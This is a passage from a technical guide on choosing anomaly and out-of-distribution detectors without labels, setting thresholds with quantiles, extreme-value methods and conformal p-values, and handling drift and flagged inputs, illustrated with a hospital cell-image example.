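**Stability.** A good detector should rank inputs in much the same way after small changes to its hyperparameters. However, a detector can meet this criterion without detecting anomalies well. For example, one that ranks images by file size is perfectly stable because it has no hyperparameters.

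The **agreement** criterion picks the detector whose ranking of the inputs agrees most with those of the other detectors. If there is one correct ranking, good detectors should all be close to it and therefore close to each other. The criterion fails when several detectors share the same mistake.

*A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven families of internal criteria on 39 tabular datasets. The 297 candidate models each combined one of eight detection algorithms with particular hyperparameters. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve for the chosen models. For the stability and agreement criteria, it uses the best version of each.

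| How to choose | Mean precision-recall area |
|---|---|
| At random from all 297 | 0.342 |
| Separation (Xie–Beni) | 0.354 |
| How easily a classifier can isolate the inputs with high scores | 0.335 |
| Stability | 0.384 |
| Agreement | 0.404 |
| Isolation forest with random hyperparameters | 0.399 |

Criteria that evaluate each detector on its own did no better than picking one at random. Ma and colleagues even gave the separation criteria the true number of anomalies, which an operator wouldn't know. The criterion in the third row requires training a classifier for every input, which took more than 16 days on the largest dataset.

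Stability and agreement beat a random pick, but both require an operator to fit 297 models, and neither was significantly better than a single isolation forest with random hyperparameters. Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the seven methods would be useful in practice.

Isolation forest with random hyperparameters did only about as well as the 84th-best of the 297 models. Some other algorithm outperformed it on 28 of the 39 datasets, but selecting models with the internal criteria did not find these better choices.

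### Testing on artificial anomalies

An operator who has no anomalies can make some. Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, did this for measurements over time, such as heartbeats and server loads:

1. Insert an artificial anomaly at a random place in an unlabelled series, for example a burst of noise or a stretch that runs too fast.
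2. Run every detector on the altered series, and count only the inserted stretch as anomalous.
3. Rank the detectors by their results, and repeat with other kinds of anomaly.
4. Combine the rankings into one.

For the last step they used the Borda count, a voting method in which a detector ranked $r$-th out of $N$ gets $N-r$ points. Suppose three tests rank detectors A, B and C in the orders ABC, ACB and BCA. A gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, B gets 3 and C gets 2, so A wins.

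Goswami and colleagues prove that the chance of putting two detectors in the wrong order is at most

$$2e^{-M\epsilon^2/2}$$

where $M$ is the number of rankings and $\epsilon$ is a positive constant. The bound shrinks as rankings are added, but it assumes that each ranking is better than random and independent of the others. Tests that alter the same series in different ways are unlikely to be fully independent.

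The team compared 19 models on ten groups of series. Their best method for combining rankings was to keep only the ranking that agreed most with the others. The model it chose was never significantly worse than the model that performed best on a labelled 20% of the series. It was significantly better than a random pick on seven of the ten groups, compared with four for the model chosen using labels. Choosing with labels was a weak baseline, because many of the series contain only one anomaly, so a fifth of them gives a noisy comparison.

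The method also relied partly on labels, because Goswami and colleagues started with nine kinds of artificial anomaly and combined only the five that had worked best on the labelled data. Two of those five, used alone, beat a random pick on eight groups, so combining rankings had no clear advantage over one well-chosen test. Choosing the detector that agreed most with its neighbours did worst, probably because bad detectors often resembled each other.

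The artificial anomalies have to resemble the real ones. The best detector in ADBench depended on the kind of anomaly, so an operator who tests on the wrong kind may pick the wrong detector. Knowledge of the field helps in designing realistic anomalies. For example, anomalies made by changing the speed of a breathing signal worked well for choosing a detector on respiration data, where slowed breathing is a common sign of sleep apnoea.

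To create test anomalies, the hospital could blur ordinary cell images, draw pen strokes on them or paste a fold across them, but it can't simulate a tumour type it has never seen. To test for new classes, it could leave one known cell type out of training and use that type as the anomaly, though it would have to retrain the classifier for the test.

### Learning from past datasets

Another approach is to use a detector that worked on similar data. Researchers call this meta-learning, and it usually works as follows:

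1. Run every candidate detector on a collection of past datasets with labelled anomalies, and record the results.
2. Describe each dataset by a list of numbers.
3. Describe the new dataset in the same way, and use the past results to predict how each detector would do on it.
4. Deploy the detector with the best prediction.

MetaOD, an early system of this kind for tables, describes a dataset by summary statistics. *Toward Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and Akoglu, 2022) points out that these statistics mainly reflect the normal data, because most rows are normal. Two tables with similar normal rows but different kinds of anomaly therefore have similar statistics, although they may need different detectors.

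ELECT treats two datasets as similar if the same detectors do well on both. It can't measure this directly on a new, unlabelled table, so it learns from past datasets how to use internal criteria to estimate which of two models is better. It runs a few models on the new table, looks for past datasets with a similar ranking, and picks another model to run. It repeats this for up to 50 models, then selects whichever of the 297 candidates did best on the most similar past datasets. This took 47 seconds per table on average.

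On the 39 tables, the model that ELECT chose ranked 90th of 297 on average, compared with 99th for MetaOD. A random choice would average about 149th. ELECT was significantly better than isolation forest and LOF, but not significantly better than MetaOD (p = 0.28) or two of the agreement criteria (p = 0.14 and 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues also took normal rows from ten datasets and added three kinds of artificial anomaly separately to each, making 30 tables. ELECT's average rank improved to 55th, while every method that relied on summary statistics averaged worse than 130th. They designed this test so that summary statistics would mislead, but it shows how much a past dataset with the right kind of anomaly can help.

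#### Images and video

In *MetaOOD*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used meta-learning to choose between image detectors. Their system converts short written descriptions of the datasets and of 11 detectors into embeddings, and a model based on decision trees uses these embeddings to predict each detector's AUROC. They trained it on dataset pairs with CIFAR-10 as ID and tested it on 24 pairs with CIFAR-100, ImageNet or Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothing) as ID.

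The right choice varied a lot between these datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.97 against every OOD set, while Openmax, which measures how far an input's logits are from those typical of each class, ranged from 0.90 to 0.94. With ImageNet as ID and iNaturalist as OOD, Openmax had an AUROC of 0.94 and Mahalanobis distance only 0.61.

MetaOOD chose significantly better detectors than all 11 alternatives, which included picking at random, always using MSP, and using the detector with the best average on past datasets. However, it needs a description of the OOD data as well as the ID data, which in the tests meant describing the digits or textures to be detected. An operator can describe an expected anomaly, such as pen marks, but not one that nobody has thought of.

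*M3OOD* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to video, with nine detectors and 12 tests. The system describes a dataset by summary statistics and features from a video network. It was not significantly better than two simpler systems, one of which reuses the detector that did best on the most similar past dataset (p = 0.06).

Choosing a detector separately for each of these 12 tests would also have gained little over always using ViM. ViM had a mean AUROC of 0.885, and picking the best detector for each test would have raised it to 0.899, although someone would need hindsight to know that ViM was a good default. Avoiding the worst detector mattered more. On new classes within one of the datasets, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.36, while every other detector had at least 0.73.

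A pretrained detector such as OUTFORMER doesn't remove the problem for tables, because the operator still has to choose between it and nearest neighbours.

### Asking a language model

An operator can describe the data to a language model and ask which detector to use. PyOD, a Python library of outlier detectors that many of these studies use, added such a feature in version 2, released in 2024.

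There is little evidence that a language model can choose a detector well. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the same descriptions of datasets and detectors that MetaOOD used, and it recommended Openmax for all 24 pairs. MetaOOD beat GPT-4o mini by a smaller margin than it beat most other alternatives. But Openmax also had the highest average AUROC on the CIFAR-10 pairs, so a fixed rule of picking the detector with the best average there would have given the same advice. In the video tests, GPT-4o mini did significantly worse than M3OOD.

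Current language models are far more capable than those tested, so these results are weak evidence of how good their advice would be. Even a stronger model can't determine from a description whether a particular network gives confident answers on folded tissue. It could be more useful for practical work, such as writing code to generate artificial anomalies and running each detector on them.

### Averaging several detectors

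An operator who can't choose between detectors can combine them without using any anomalies. The detectors' scores are on different scales, so the operator first has to convert them. One way is to replace each score with the share of ID calibration images that have a lower score. If 97% of calibration images have a lower energy than a new image and 60% have a smaller Mahalanobis distance, the new image's converted scores are 0.97 and 0.60, and their average is 0.785.

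Averaging several detectors usually works better than picking one at random, but not as well as using the best one. In the tissue test, Wisell and Sekeh ran nine detectors, which had a mean AUROC of about 0.60 on validation images. On the test images, the nine detectors averaged together had an AUROC of 0.69, while the best single detector had 0.80. MetaOOD, M3OOD and ELECT each did significantly better than an average of all their candidate detectors.

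The result depends on which detectors are in the pool. Of the nine in the tissue test, four did worse than guessing. The other five, Mahalanobis distance and four related detectors that the researchers had designed, produced very similar rankings. If the pool had contained only one of those five, the four bad detectors would have outweighed it in the average. An operator should therefore include only one detector of each type.

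Idan (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models*, looks for groups of five detectors that broadly agree on which inputs are highly anomalous but disagree on the exact order of fairly normal inputs. The agreement suggests that the detectors are right, and the disagreement suggests that they work differently and won't share the same errors.

The groups chosen this way beat the average single detector on all nine datasets in the comparison. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.12 to 0.29 on credit card fraud and from 0.39 to 0.48 on gamma-ray measurements. This is compatible with the results of Ma and colleagues, who also found that agreement beats a random choice. Beating the average detector doesn't show that agreement beats a good default such as isolation forest. Idan set several parts of the method to whatever worked best in the experiments,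 so results on new data may be worse.

### What a few labels add

A small number of labelled anomalies can achieve more than most of these methods. SABRE, the system that Wisell and Sekeh built, uses a labelled sample to measure each detector's AUROC, $A_m$, and gives the detector a weight of

$$w_m = \max(0,\; 2A_m - 1)$$

A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 gets a weight of 0.60, one with 0.55 gets 0.10, and one at or below 0.5 gets zero. The final score is the weighted average of the converted scores.

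SABRE also uses three language-model agents to choose which detectors to run on each image, summarise the evidence and learn from past mistakes. The table compares ways of choosing and combining detectors on the tissue images, using 150 labelled images to set the weights.

| Method | AUROC | Detectors run per image |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, equal weights | 0.69 | 9 |
| All nine, weighted | 0.79 | 9 |
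| Random choice of detectors, same weights | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| SABRE's agents, same weights | 0.76 | 2.6 |
| Best single detector | 0.80 | 1 |

Random choice did as well as the agents, so the improvement came from the weights, which an operator can compute with one line of code. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of deploying the detector with the highest AUROC on the labelled sample. That would probably have come close to 0.80 and needed only one detector per image.

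With only 50 labelled images, SABRE's AUROC was 0.78. It was 0.76 with 100 or 150 images, 0.72 with 200 and 0.76 with 250, which looks like random variation. With 25 ID and 25 OOD images, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.08. Fifty images are therefore enough to tell a detector with an AUROC of 0.31 from one with 0.80, but not to rank two detectors at 0.78 and 0.80.

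Reversing the sign of MCM's score would have raised its AUROC from 0.31 to 0.69. Giving the score zero weight is safer, because the reversal may help only with the kinds of anomaly in the sample.

Finding OOD images to label can take the most work. Half the labelled images in these tests were OOD, but if 1 in 100 of a hospital's images is OOD, finding 25 by checking images at random takes about 2,500 checks. The labelled OOD images also came from the same three tissue types as the test images, and labels for known anomalies may not help to choose a detector for new ones.

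No weighting can help if every detector fails. On stomach tissue from another source, the best of the nine detectors had an AUROC of only 0.54. Changing the encoder can then help more than changing the detector. On the colorectal images, the best detector's AUROC was 0.80 with CLIP and 0.94 with BiomedCLIP, a similar model for biomedical images.

#### An example with four detectors

Suppose the hospital tries MSP, MaxLogit, energy and Mahalanobis distance on six images. A to D show ordinary cells, though A and B are pale and hard to classify. E has a pen mark and F has a tissue fold, but nobody has labelled them yet. The table shows how each detector ranks the images, with 6 as the strangest.

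| Detector | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average disagreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 pairs | 0.375 |
| MaxLogit | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.7 pairs | 0.25 |
| Energy | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.3 pairs | 0.125 |
| Mahalanobis | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5.3 pairs | 0.875 |

Six images form 15 pairs. MSP and MaxLogit disagree on the order of two of these pairs (A and B, D and F). MaxLogit disagrees with the other three detectors on 2, 1 and 5 pairs, an average of 2.7, the lowest in the table. The agreement criterion therefore selects MaxLogit and ranks Mahalanobis distance last.

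The three logit scores agree because they all use the same logits, and the classifier happens to be confident about the fold. Averaging the ranks doesn't help either, since the average ranks of A to F are 5.5, 4.75, 3, 1.5, 4.25 and 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.375.

If a pathologist labels the six images, the hospital can compute the AUROCs in the last column. The weights are then 0 for the three logit scores and 0.75 for Mahalanobis distance, so the weighted average uses Mahalanobis distance alone. But six labels are too few to rely on. With two OOD and four ID images, a detector that scores images at random would reach an AUROC of at least 0.875 2 times in 15, and the chance that at least one of four such detectors would do so is higher.

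### Choosing within a scenario

Past results are more useful if they come from similar applications. Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) argue in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that current benchmarks mix applications with too little in common. To illustrate this, they made a detector that counts how many of an input's features are below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. On ADBench it ranked second of five, slightly ahead of Deep SVDD, GOAD and one-class SVM, though the differences were not significant. But it can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because neither coordinate is extreme.

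They propose grouping applications into scenarios. Two applications belong to the same scenario if they match in every property that affects the choice of data, detector or measure of success. The list of candidate properties includes:

- the type of anomaly and how common it is
- the type of data and the number of dimensions
- whether any labels are available
- whether inputs arrive in batches or need an immediate answer
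- whether missed anomalies or false alarms matter more.

Two tasks in the same field, such as medicine, may need different detectors. Detecting errors in a medical database may have more in common with finding unusual objects in astronomy data than with monitoring patients in intensive care, where an alarm has to sound at once.

Röchner and colleagues argue that a detector's result on one dataset is evidence, though not a guarantee, of how it will do on the next dataset in the same scenario. They don't test this, but ELECT's improvement from 90th to 55th place when past datasets included the same kind of anomaly gives it some support.

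The tissue results suggest that detector rankings carry over to new data better than AUROC scores do. When Wisell and Sekeh switched to colorectal tissue from other patients, with a different scanner and stain, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.80 to 0.71, but it was still the best of the nine detectors. On stomach tissue it fell to 0.54, within 0.01 of the best, while MSP and MCM stayed below 0.5. A hospital that relied on the first colorectal results would have chosen a reasonable detector for both new datasets, but would have overestimated how well it worked, especially on stomach tissue.

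For post-hoc detectors, the list should also include the classifier and how it was trained. Krumpl and colleagues found that changing only the training recipe can make ReAct fail on the same images, so two hospitals with identical slides may need different detectors if their classifiers were trained differently.

### A procedure by available data

An operator can start at the first step and continue as far as the data allow.

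1. **No data yet.** Write down the scenario, including the anomalies to catch, and pick three to five detectors that work in different ways. For the hospital, these could be MSP, Mahalanobis++, nearest neighbours and an autoencoder. Remove any that can't meet the limits on time or memory.
2. **Normal data only.** Make artificial anomalies of each expected kind, in a mild and a severe form, and compare the detectors on each kind separately. Drop any detector that does no better than guessing on a kind that matters. If a public dataset fits the same scenario, repeat the comparison there. If neither test is possible, nearest neighbours is a reasonable default for tables and text embeddings, but the operator should treat it as untested.
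3. **Normal data and unlabelled inputs from deployment.** Take the 50 highest-scoring inputs from each detector, mix them together and have someone check them without knowing which detector chose which. With four detectors, this means at most 200 checks. Count the real anomalies in each detector's 50. Small differences in the counts may be luck.
4. **Between 10 and 50 labelled anomalies.** Compute each detector's AUROC on them and on a similar number of normal inputs. Reject detectors near or below 0.5. If one of the rest is clearly ahead, use it. If several are too close to separate, use the cheapest, or average them if the extra running time is acceptable. Anomalies from step 3 favour the detectors that found them, so it is better to use ones that came to light in some other way, such as complaints or audits.
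5. **A hundred or more anomalies of each kind.** Set each detector's threshold on the calibration set, and compare how many anomalies of each kind it misses. The hospital can do this with half of its 200 images of each kind and keep the other half for the final test. With 100 images, a measured miss rate of 20% has a margin of about 8 percentage points. To estimate how a detector would handle an unexpected kind, choose the detector without one of the known kinds and then test it on that kind.

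## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Once the hospital has chosen a detector, it has to decide how high a score must be before the system flags an image.

### A quantile of the calibration scores

The usual method is to score held-out ID examples and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that the system rejects about 5% of known inputs. *Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option* (2022) does this for internet traffic. With its limit of 2%, the hospital would score its 2,000 calibration images and flag any new image that scores above the 40th-highest. It can't use the images it fitted the detector on, because their scores tend to be too low.

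The true false-flag rate will not be exactly 2%, because another sample of 2,000 images would have a different 40th-highest score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out how much it varies. If there are $n$ calibration images and the threshold is the $r$-th highest score, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $r$ and $n+1-r$. Its mean is $r/(n+1)$, and its relative spread is roughly $1/\sqrt{r}$. For a target of 2%, this gives:

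| Calibration images | Threshold | True false-flag rate, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4th-highest score | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| 2,000 | 40th-highest score | 1.4% to 2.7% |
| 20,000 | 400th-highest score | 1.8% to 2.2% |

With the threshold at the 40th-highest score, the hospital has only about an even chance of staying under its limit. Moving it to the 32nd-highest raises that chance to about 90%, but the detector then misses a few more OOD images. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, so it understates the uncertainty if the 2,000 cells come from only 20 slides.

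### How many flags are correct

Ordinary inputs usually far outnumber OOD ones, so even a false-flag rate of 5% can make most flags false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of the other 9,900. Any detector would then raise 495 false alarms. On a deliberately hard image set, the lowest FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured for a post-hoc score was 64.4%. At that rate, the detector would catch about 36 of the 100 OOD inputs, and only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

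| ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs missed | False alarms | OOD inputs caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64.4% | 495 | 36 | 7% |
| 5% | 20% | 495 | 80 | 14% |
| 5% | None | 495 | 100 | 17% |
| 2% | 10% | 198 | 90 | 31% |

At this threshold, five out of six flags are false even if the detector catches every OOD input. Most flags are also false in the last row, which uses the limits in the hospital's specification. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 20% would catch 8 of them and raise about 508 flags in total.

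### Choosing a threshold from costs

Whether 7% is acceptable depends on what a review costs and what a miss costs. Let $c$ be the cost of reviewing one flagged input and $M$ the cost of accepting one OOD input. If reviewers always recognise an OOD input, flagging costs $c$ and accepting costs $M$ times the probability that the input is OOD. It is therefore worth flagging an input when

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid \text{score}) > \frac{c}{M}$$

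If a miss costs as much as 20 reviews, the system should flag every input with more than a 5% chance of being OOD.

The table below shows this for the same 10,000 inputs, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the AUROC is 0.98. The last three columns give the total loss, measured in reviews, for three values of the loss per miss.

| ID inputs flagged | Inputs to review | OOD inputs missed | Miss costs 5 reviews | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 50 |
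|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,085 | 5 | 1,110 | 1,185 | 1,335 |
| 5% | 585 | 10 | 635 | 785 | **1,085** |
| 2% | 278 | 20 | 378 | **678** | 1,278 |
| 0.5% | 113 | 37 | **298** | 853 | 1,963 |
| 0.1% | 53 | 57 | 338 | 1,193 | 2,903 |

The best threshold moves from 0.5% to 5% as misses become more harmful relative to reviews. The same arithmetic shows when a weak detector is worth running. The detector with an FPR95 of 64.4% requires 531 reviews to catch 36 OOD inputs, so at that threshold it is better than no detector only if a miss is worse than having to do about 15 reviews.

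This calculation depends on how often OOD inputs occur and how many the detector misses at each threshold, and neither can be estimated from ordinary data. The hospital can estimate the first by auditing randomly chosen cells and the second from its test images of pen marks and folds. Until it has both estimates, it can set the threshold by how many images staff can review. If they can review 100 of every 10,000, the false-flag rate has to stay below 1%.

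### The best detector can depend on the threshold

*Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, 2025) compared ODIN with GradBP on internet traffic. GradBP flags an input if training the network on it would produce a large gradient in the layer before the output. The team used two classifiers, one that separated benign traffic from malware and one that recognised eight kinds of application. For each classifier, they set the thresholds to flag a fixed share of all the test traffic. The table gives the share of OOD traffic caught, with the share of ID traffic flagged in brackets.

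| All traffic flagged | Malware task, ODIN | Malware task, GradBP | Application task, ODIN | Application task, GradBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% (3%) | 30% (3%) | 21% (7%) | 20% (7%) |
| 30% | 66% (18%) | 82% (12%) | 70% (20%) | 59% (22%) |
| 50% | 75% (41%) | 98% (33%) | 92% (39%) | 84% (41%) |

When the detectors flagged 10% of traffic, there was no reason to prefer either one. At 30%, GradBP was clearly better for malware and ODIN for applications. The low flagging rate partly explains the tie at 10%. The malware figures imply that about a quarter of the traffic was OOD, so flagging 10% of all traffic could catch at most about 40% of the OOD traffic.

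Most of these thresholds flag a far larger share of ID traffic than a hospital could tolerate for its cell images, so the results are little help in predicting which detector would do best at a 2% limit. The team also tested a classifier with an extra "unknown" class, trained on examples from the same collection that supplied the OOD test traffic. It caught 86% of the OOD traffic in the malware task and 54% in the application task, while flagging about 2% of ID traffic in each.

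Moving the threshold can't help when known and unknown inputs have overlapping scores. *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* (2026) found that a classifier's confidence scores for known and unknown services overlapped almost completely on Freenet, an anonymous network, but were partly separable on Tor.

### Fixed shares and extreme values

Many outlier libraries take a contamination rate, the share of the data that the operator expects to be anomalous, and set the threshold to flag that share of the training data. If the training data are clean, this is a quantile threshold, but it has the disadvantage of being computed from training scores. If they aren't clean, the quality of the threshold depends on how accurately the operator guessed the rate.

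Some operators instead flag a fixed share of every new batch, as Meiri and colleagues did in their tests. This makes the workload predictable, but the number of flags doesn't change with the number of OOD images. An operator who flags the top 1% of 10,000 images gets 100 false alarms on a day with no OOD images. On a day when a fault spoils 1,000 images, the same rule misses at least 900 of them.

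Extreme-value thresholds are meant for very low false-flag rates. If the hospital wanted a rate of 0.1%, only two of its 2,000 calibration images would lie in that part of the distribution, too few for a reliable quantile. The peaks-over-threshold method uses more of the upper tail:

1. Choose a preliminary threshold $u$, such as the 98th percentile, and let $p_u$ be the share of calibration scores above it.
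2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of tails, to the amounts by which those scores exceed $u$. It has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, and a larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail.
3. Extrapolate to the target rate $\alpha$:

$$T = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

Suppose $u = 10$, $p_u = 0.02$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. The threshold is 17.0 if $\xi = 0.1$ and 19.7 if $\xi = 0.3$. With 40 scores above $u$, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.17, so 40 scores are too few to reliably distinguish these two cases.

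Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, used this method on measurements from two space missions. They refitted the threshold every month, used a plain quantile instead when fewer than 30 scores exceeded $u$, and limited changes in the threshold to 5% a month. Event-level precision and recall were 0.85 and 0.41 on the first mission and 0.72 and 0.62 on the second.

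They describe their $\alpha$ of 1% as a target, not a guaranteed false-positive rate. Judging by the true negative rates, the system exceeded it on both missions, flagging 2.3% of normal samples on one and 19.9% on the other. Changing telemetry probably explains some of the excess, and the team's merging of alarms less than six hours apart may also contribute. They didn't compare the method with a plain quantile on the same scores, so it is unclear how much the extrapolation helped.

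### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns a score into its rank among the calibration scores. For $n$ calibration inputs with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

With 999 calibration images, a new image that scores below exactly four of them has a p-value of $5/1000 = 0.005$. If it scores above all 999, its p-value is 0.001, the smallest possible.

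The p-value of an ID input satisfies $P(p(x) \le t) \le t$ for any $t$, so an operator who flags inputs with p-values up to 0.02 flags an ID input with a probability of at most 2%. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 2% chance of being in the top 20.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but readings that drift over time don't. The detector must also stay fixed after fitting. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) warns that PyOD's version of ECOD breaks this rule, so its p-values aren't valid.

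The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even random scores satisfy it. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that an image has a 1% chance of being ordinary, since that chance depends on how common OOD images are. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the false alarm rate for any one set can be higher than the guaranteed level, as the table of Beta ranges shows. For a single image, flagging at a p-value of 0.02 is the same as using the quantile threshold. The p-values are more useful when an operator screens many inputs together.

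### Limiting the share of false flags in a batch

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when there are no flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level $\alpha$ for a batch of $m$ inputs. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\alpha}{m}$$

and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values.

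For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and ten inputs have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.03, 0.11 and six above 0.25. The limits for the first four are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and they rise to 0.2 for the tenth. The third p-value is within its limit but all later ones exceed theirs, so the procedure flags three inputs.

The standard proof that the procedure works assumes independent p-values, but all the p-values in a batch share one calibration set. If that set's scores happen to be low, every p-value in the batch is too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works because this kind of dependence is positive. Other methods fail, including Fisher's test, which combines p-values to check whether a batch contains any outlier. At its usual setting, Fisher's test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, the rate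 approaches 20.5% in large samples.

They also tested the procedure on tabular data, using an isolation forest and a refinement that estimates the share of normal rows. The target was 20%, and 10% of the rows in each test set were outliers. The stricter version in the table raises the p-values so that the guarantee holds for at least 90% of calibration sets, rather than only on average. The 90th percentile shows how high the share of false flags rose with unlucky data.

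| Dataset | Standard, mean false share | Standard, 90th percentile | Standard, outliers caught | Stricter, 90th percentile | Stricter, outliers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98% | 19.8% | 98% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 68% | 20.2% | 61% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 42% | 17.3% | 10% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 18% | 17.0% | 6% |

On average, the share of alarms that were false was close to the target on all four datasets, even where the detector caught few outliers. With the extra protection, the detector caught almost as many outliers as before on Shuttle but lost most of its catches on Digits.

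#### When the procedure can't flag anything

Because no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, the procedure flags either no inputs or at least $m/(\alpha(n+1))$ of them. For 10,000 inputs, 999 calibration points and $\alpha = 0.1$, this minimum is 100. For the hospital, with 2,000 calibration images and 5,000 cells on a slide, it is 25 at the same $\alpha$. A pen mark across ten cells would therefore probably go unflagged, even if the detector scored all ten above every calibration image.

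Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, calculated how sharp this limit is. With 1,000 calibration points, a batch of 1,000 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a perfect detector catches every anomaly if there are ten, but an average of 3% if there are five.

AUROC is a poor guide here because only the extreme upper tail of the scores matters. In one simulation with the same settings and 5% anomalies, two detectors both had an AUROC of 0.9, but one caught 49.5% of the anomalies and the other 0.02%.

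A decision about one input also depends on the others in its batch. In another simulation, with an AUROC of 0.99, the procedure flagged a lone anomaly 75% of the time in a batch of 25 and 45% of the time in a batch of 250. It would be hard to explain to a pathologist why the same cell is flagged on a small slide but not on a large one. A fixed threshold is better for the hospital's routine work. The batch procedure is better for searching an archive, where staff want most of the flagged items to be worth reading and the calibration set can be large.

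The false discovery rate is also an average, so the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms can exceed it in any one batch. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops bounds on the actual share.

### What drift does to the guarantee

All these thresholds depend on ordinary inputs continuing to resemble the calibration set. *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) found that detectors tuned to flag 5% of benign traffic flagged over 70% of benign traffic from a different network. The p-values were still calculated correctly, but from calibration data that didn't represent the new network.

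If the mix of ordinary inputs has changed but the meaning of "ordinary" hasn't, an operator can weight each calibration input by $w(x)$, the ratio of its probability density in deployment to its density in the calibration data, and compute the p-value from weighted counts. This gives more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new ones. With the correct weights, the guarantee for a single input holds again. However, the operator has to estimate the weights, and weighting can't make up for inputs missing from the calibration set.

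*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) tested such weights on deliberately altered traffic. Coverage, the rate at which a conformal method's answer holds, should have been 95%. Weighting raised it from about 84% to 90% on one dataset, but from below 10% to only 51% on average on another. At one strength of alteration, coverage with weighting was 16%, 73% and 64% in three repetitions, because almost all the weight fell on a few calibration points. The hospital has ordinary images from scanner B, so drawing a separate calibration set from them is safer than reweighting the images from scanner A.

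A stream of p-values can also reveal drift. The p-values of ordinary inputs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a long run of small ones suggests the inputs have changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ for each new input. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Under ideal conditions, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 without drift is at most 1%. Those conditions include updating the calibration data as inputs arrive, so with a fixed calibration set the 1% is only a rough guide.

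## Acting on a flag and keeping the detector working

A correct flag prevents harm only if the system around the model responds safely and in time. A pathologist can look at a flagged cell image the next morning, while a car at 45 mph travels about 20 metres per second. Before choosing a response, the operator should add up the time needed to raise the flag, decide what to do and do it, and compare the total with the time left before harm occurs.

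### Choosing a response

The simplest response to a flag is to withhold the answer. This causes errors when the next step treats a missing answer as a negative one. For example, pathologists count mitotic figures to help grade a breast tumour. If a slide has 12 and the detector flags 4 because they lie under a tissue fold, software that skips flagged cells will report 8, and the tumour will look less aggressive than it is. The software should therefore also report how many cells it skipped and where they are.

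A fallback is a simpler model or rule that handles only flagged inputs. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide, and the hospital has to test it on slides with folds and pen marks. A second classifier trained on the same slides as the main model may well fail on the same images. A fallback that uses a different sensor is less likely to share the main model's errors.

Human review depends on the reviewers' time and attention. When OOD inputs are rare, most flags are false alarms, and reviewers may start approving flagged inputs out of habit. The hospital can check for this by adding images already known to be in or out of distribution to the queue and counting how many of the OOD ones the reviewers catch.

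A controlled stop brings a machine to a state in which it can safely wait, but some machines have no such state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a collision. False alarms are also harmful for such machines, so engineers are tempted to delay or weaken the response, as Uber's engineers did in a test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### The Tempe crash

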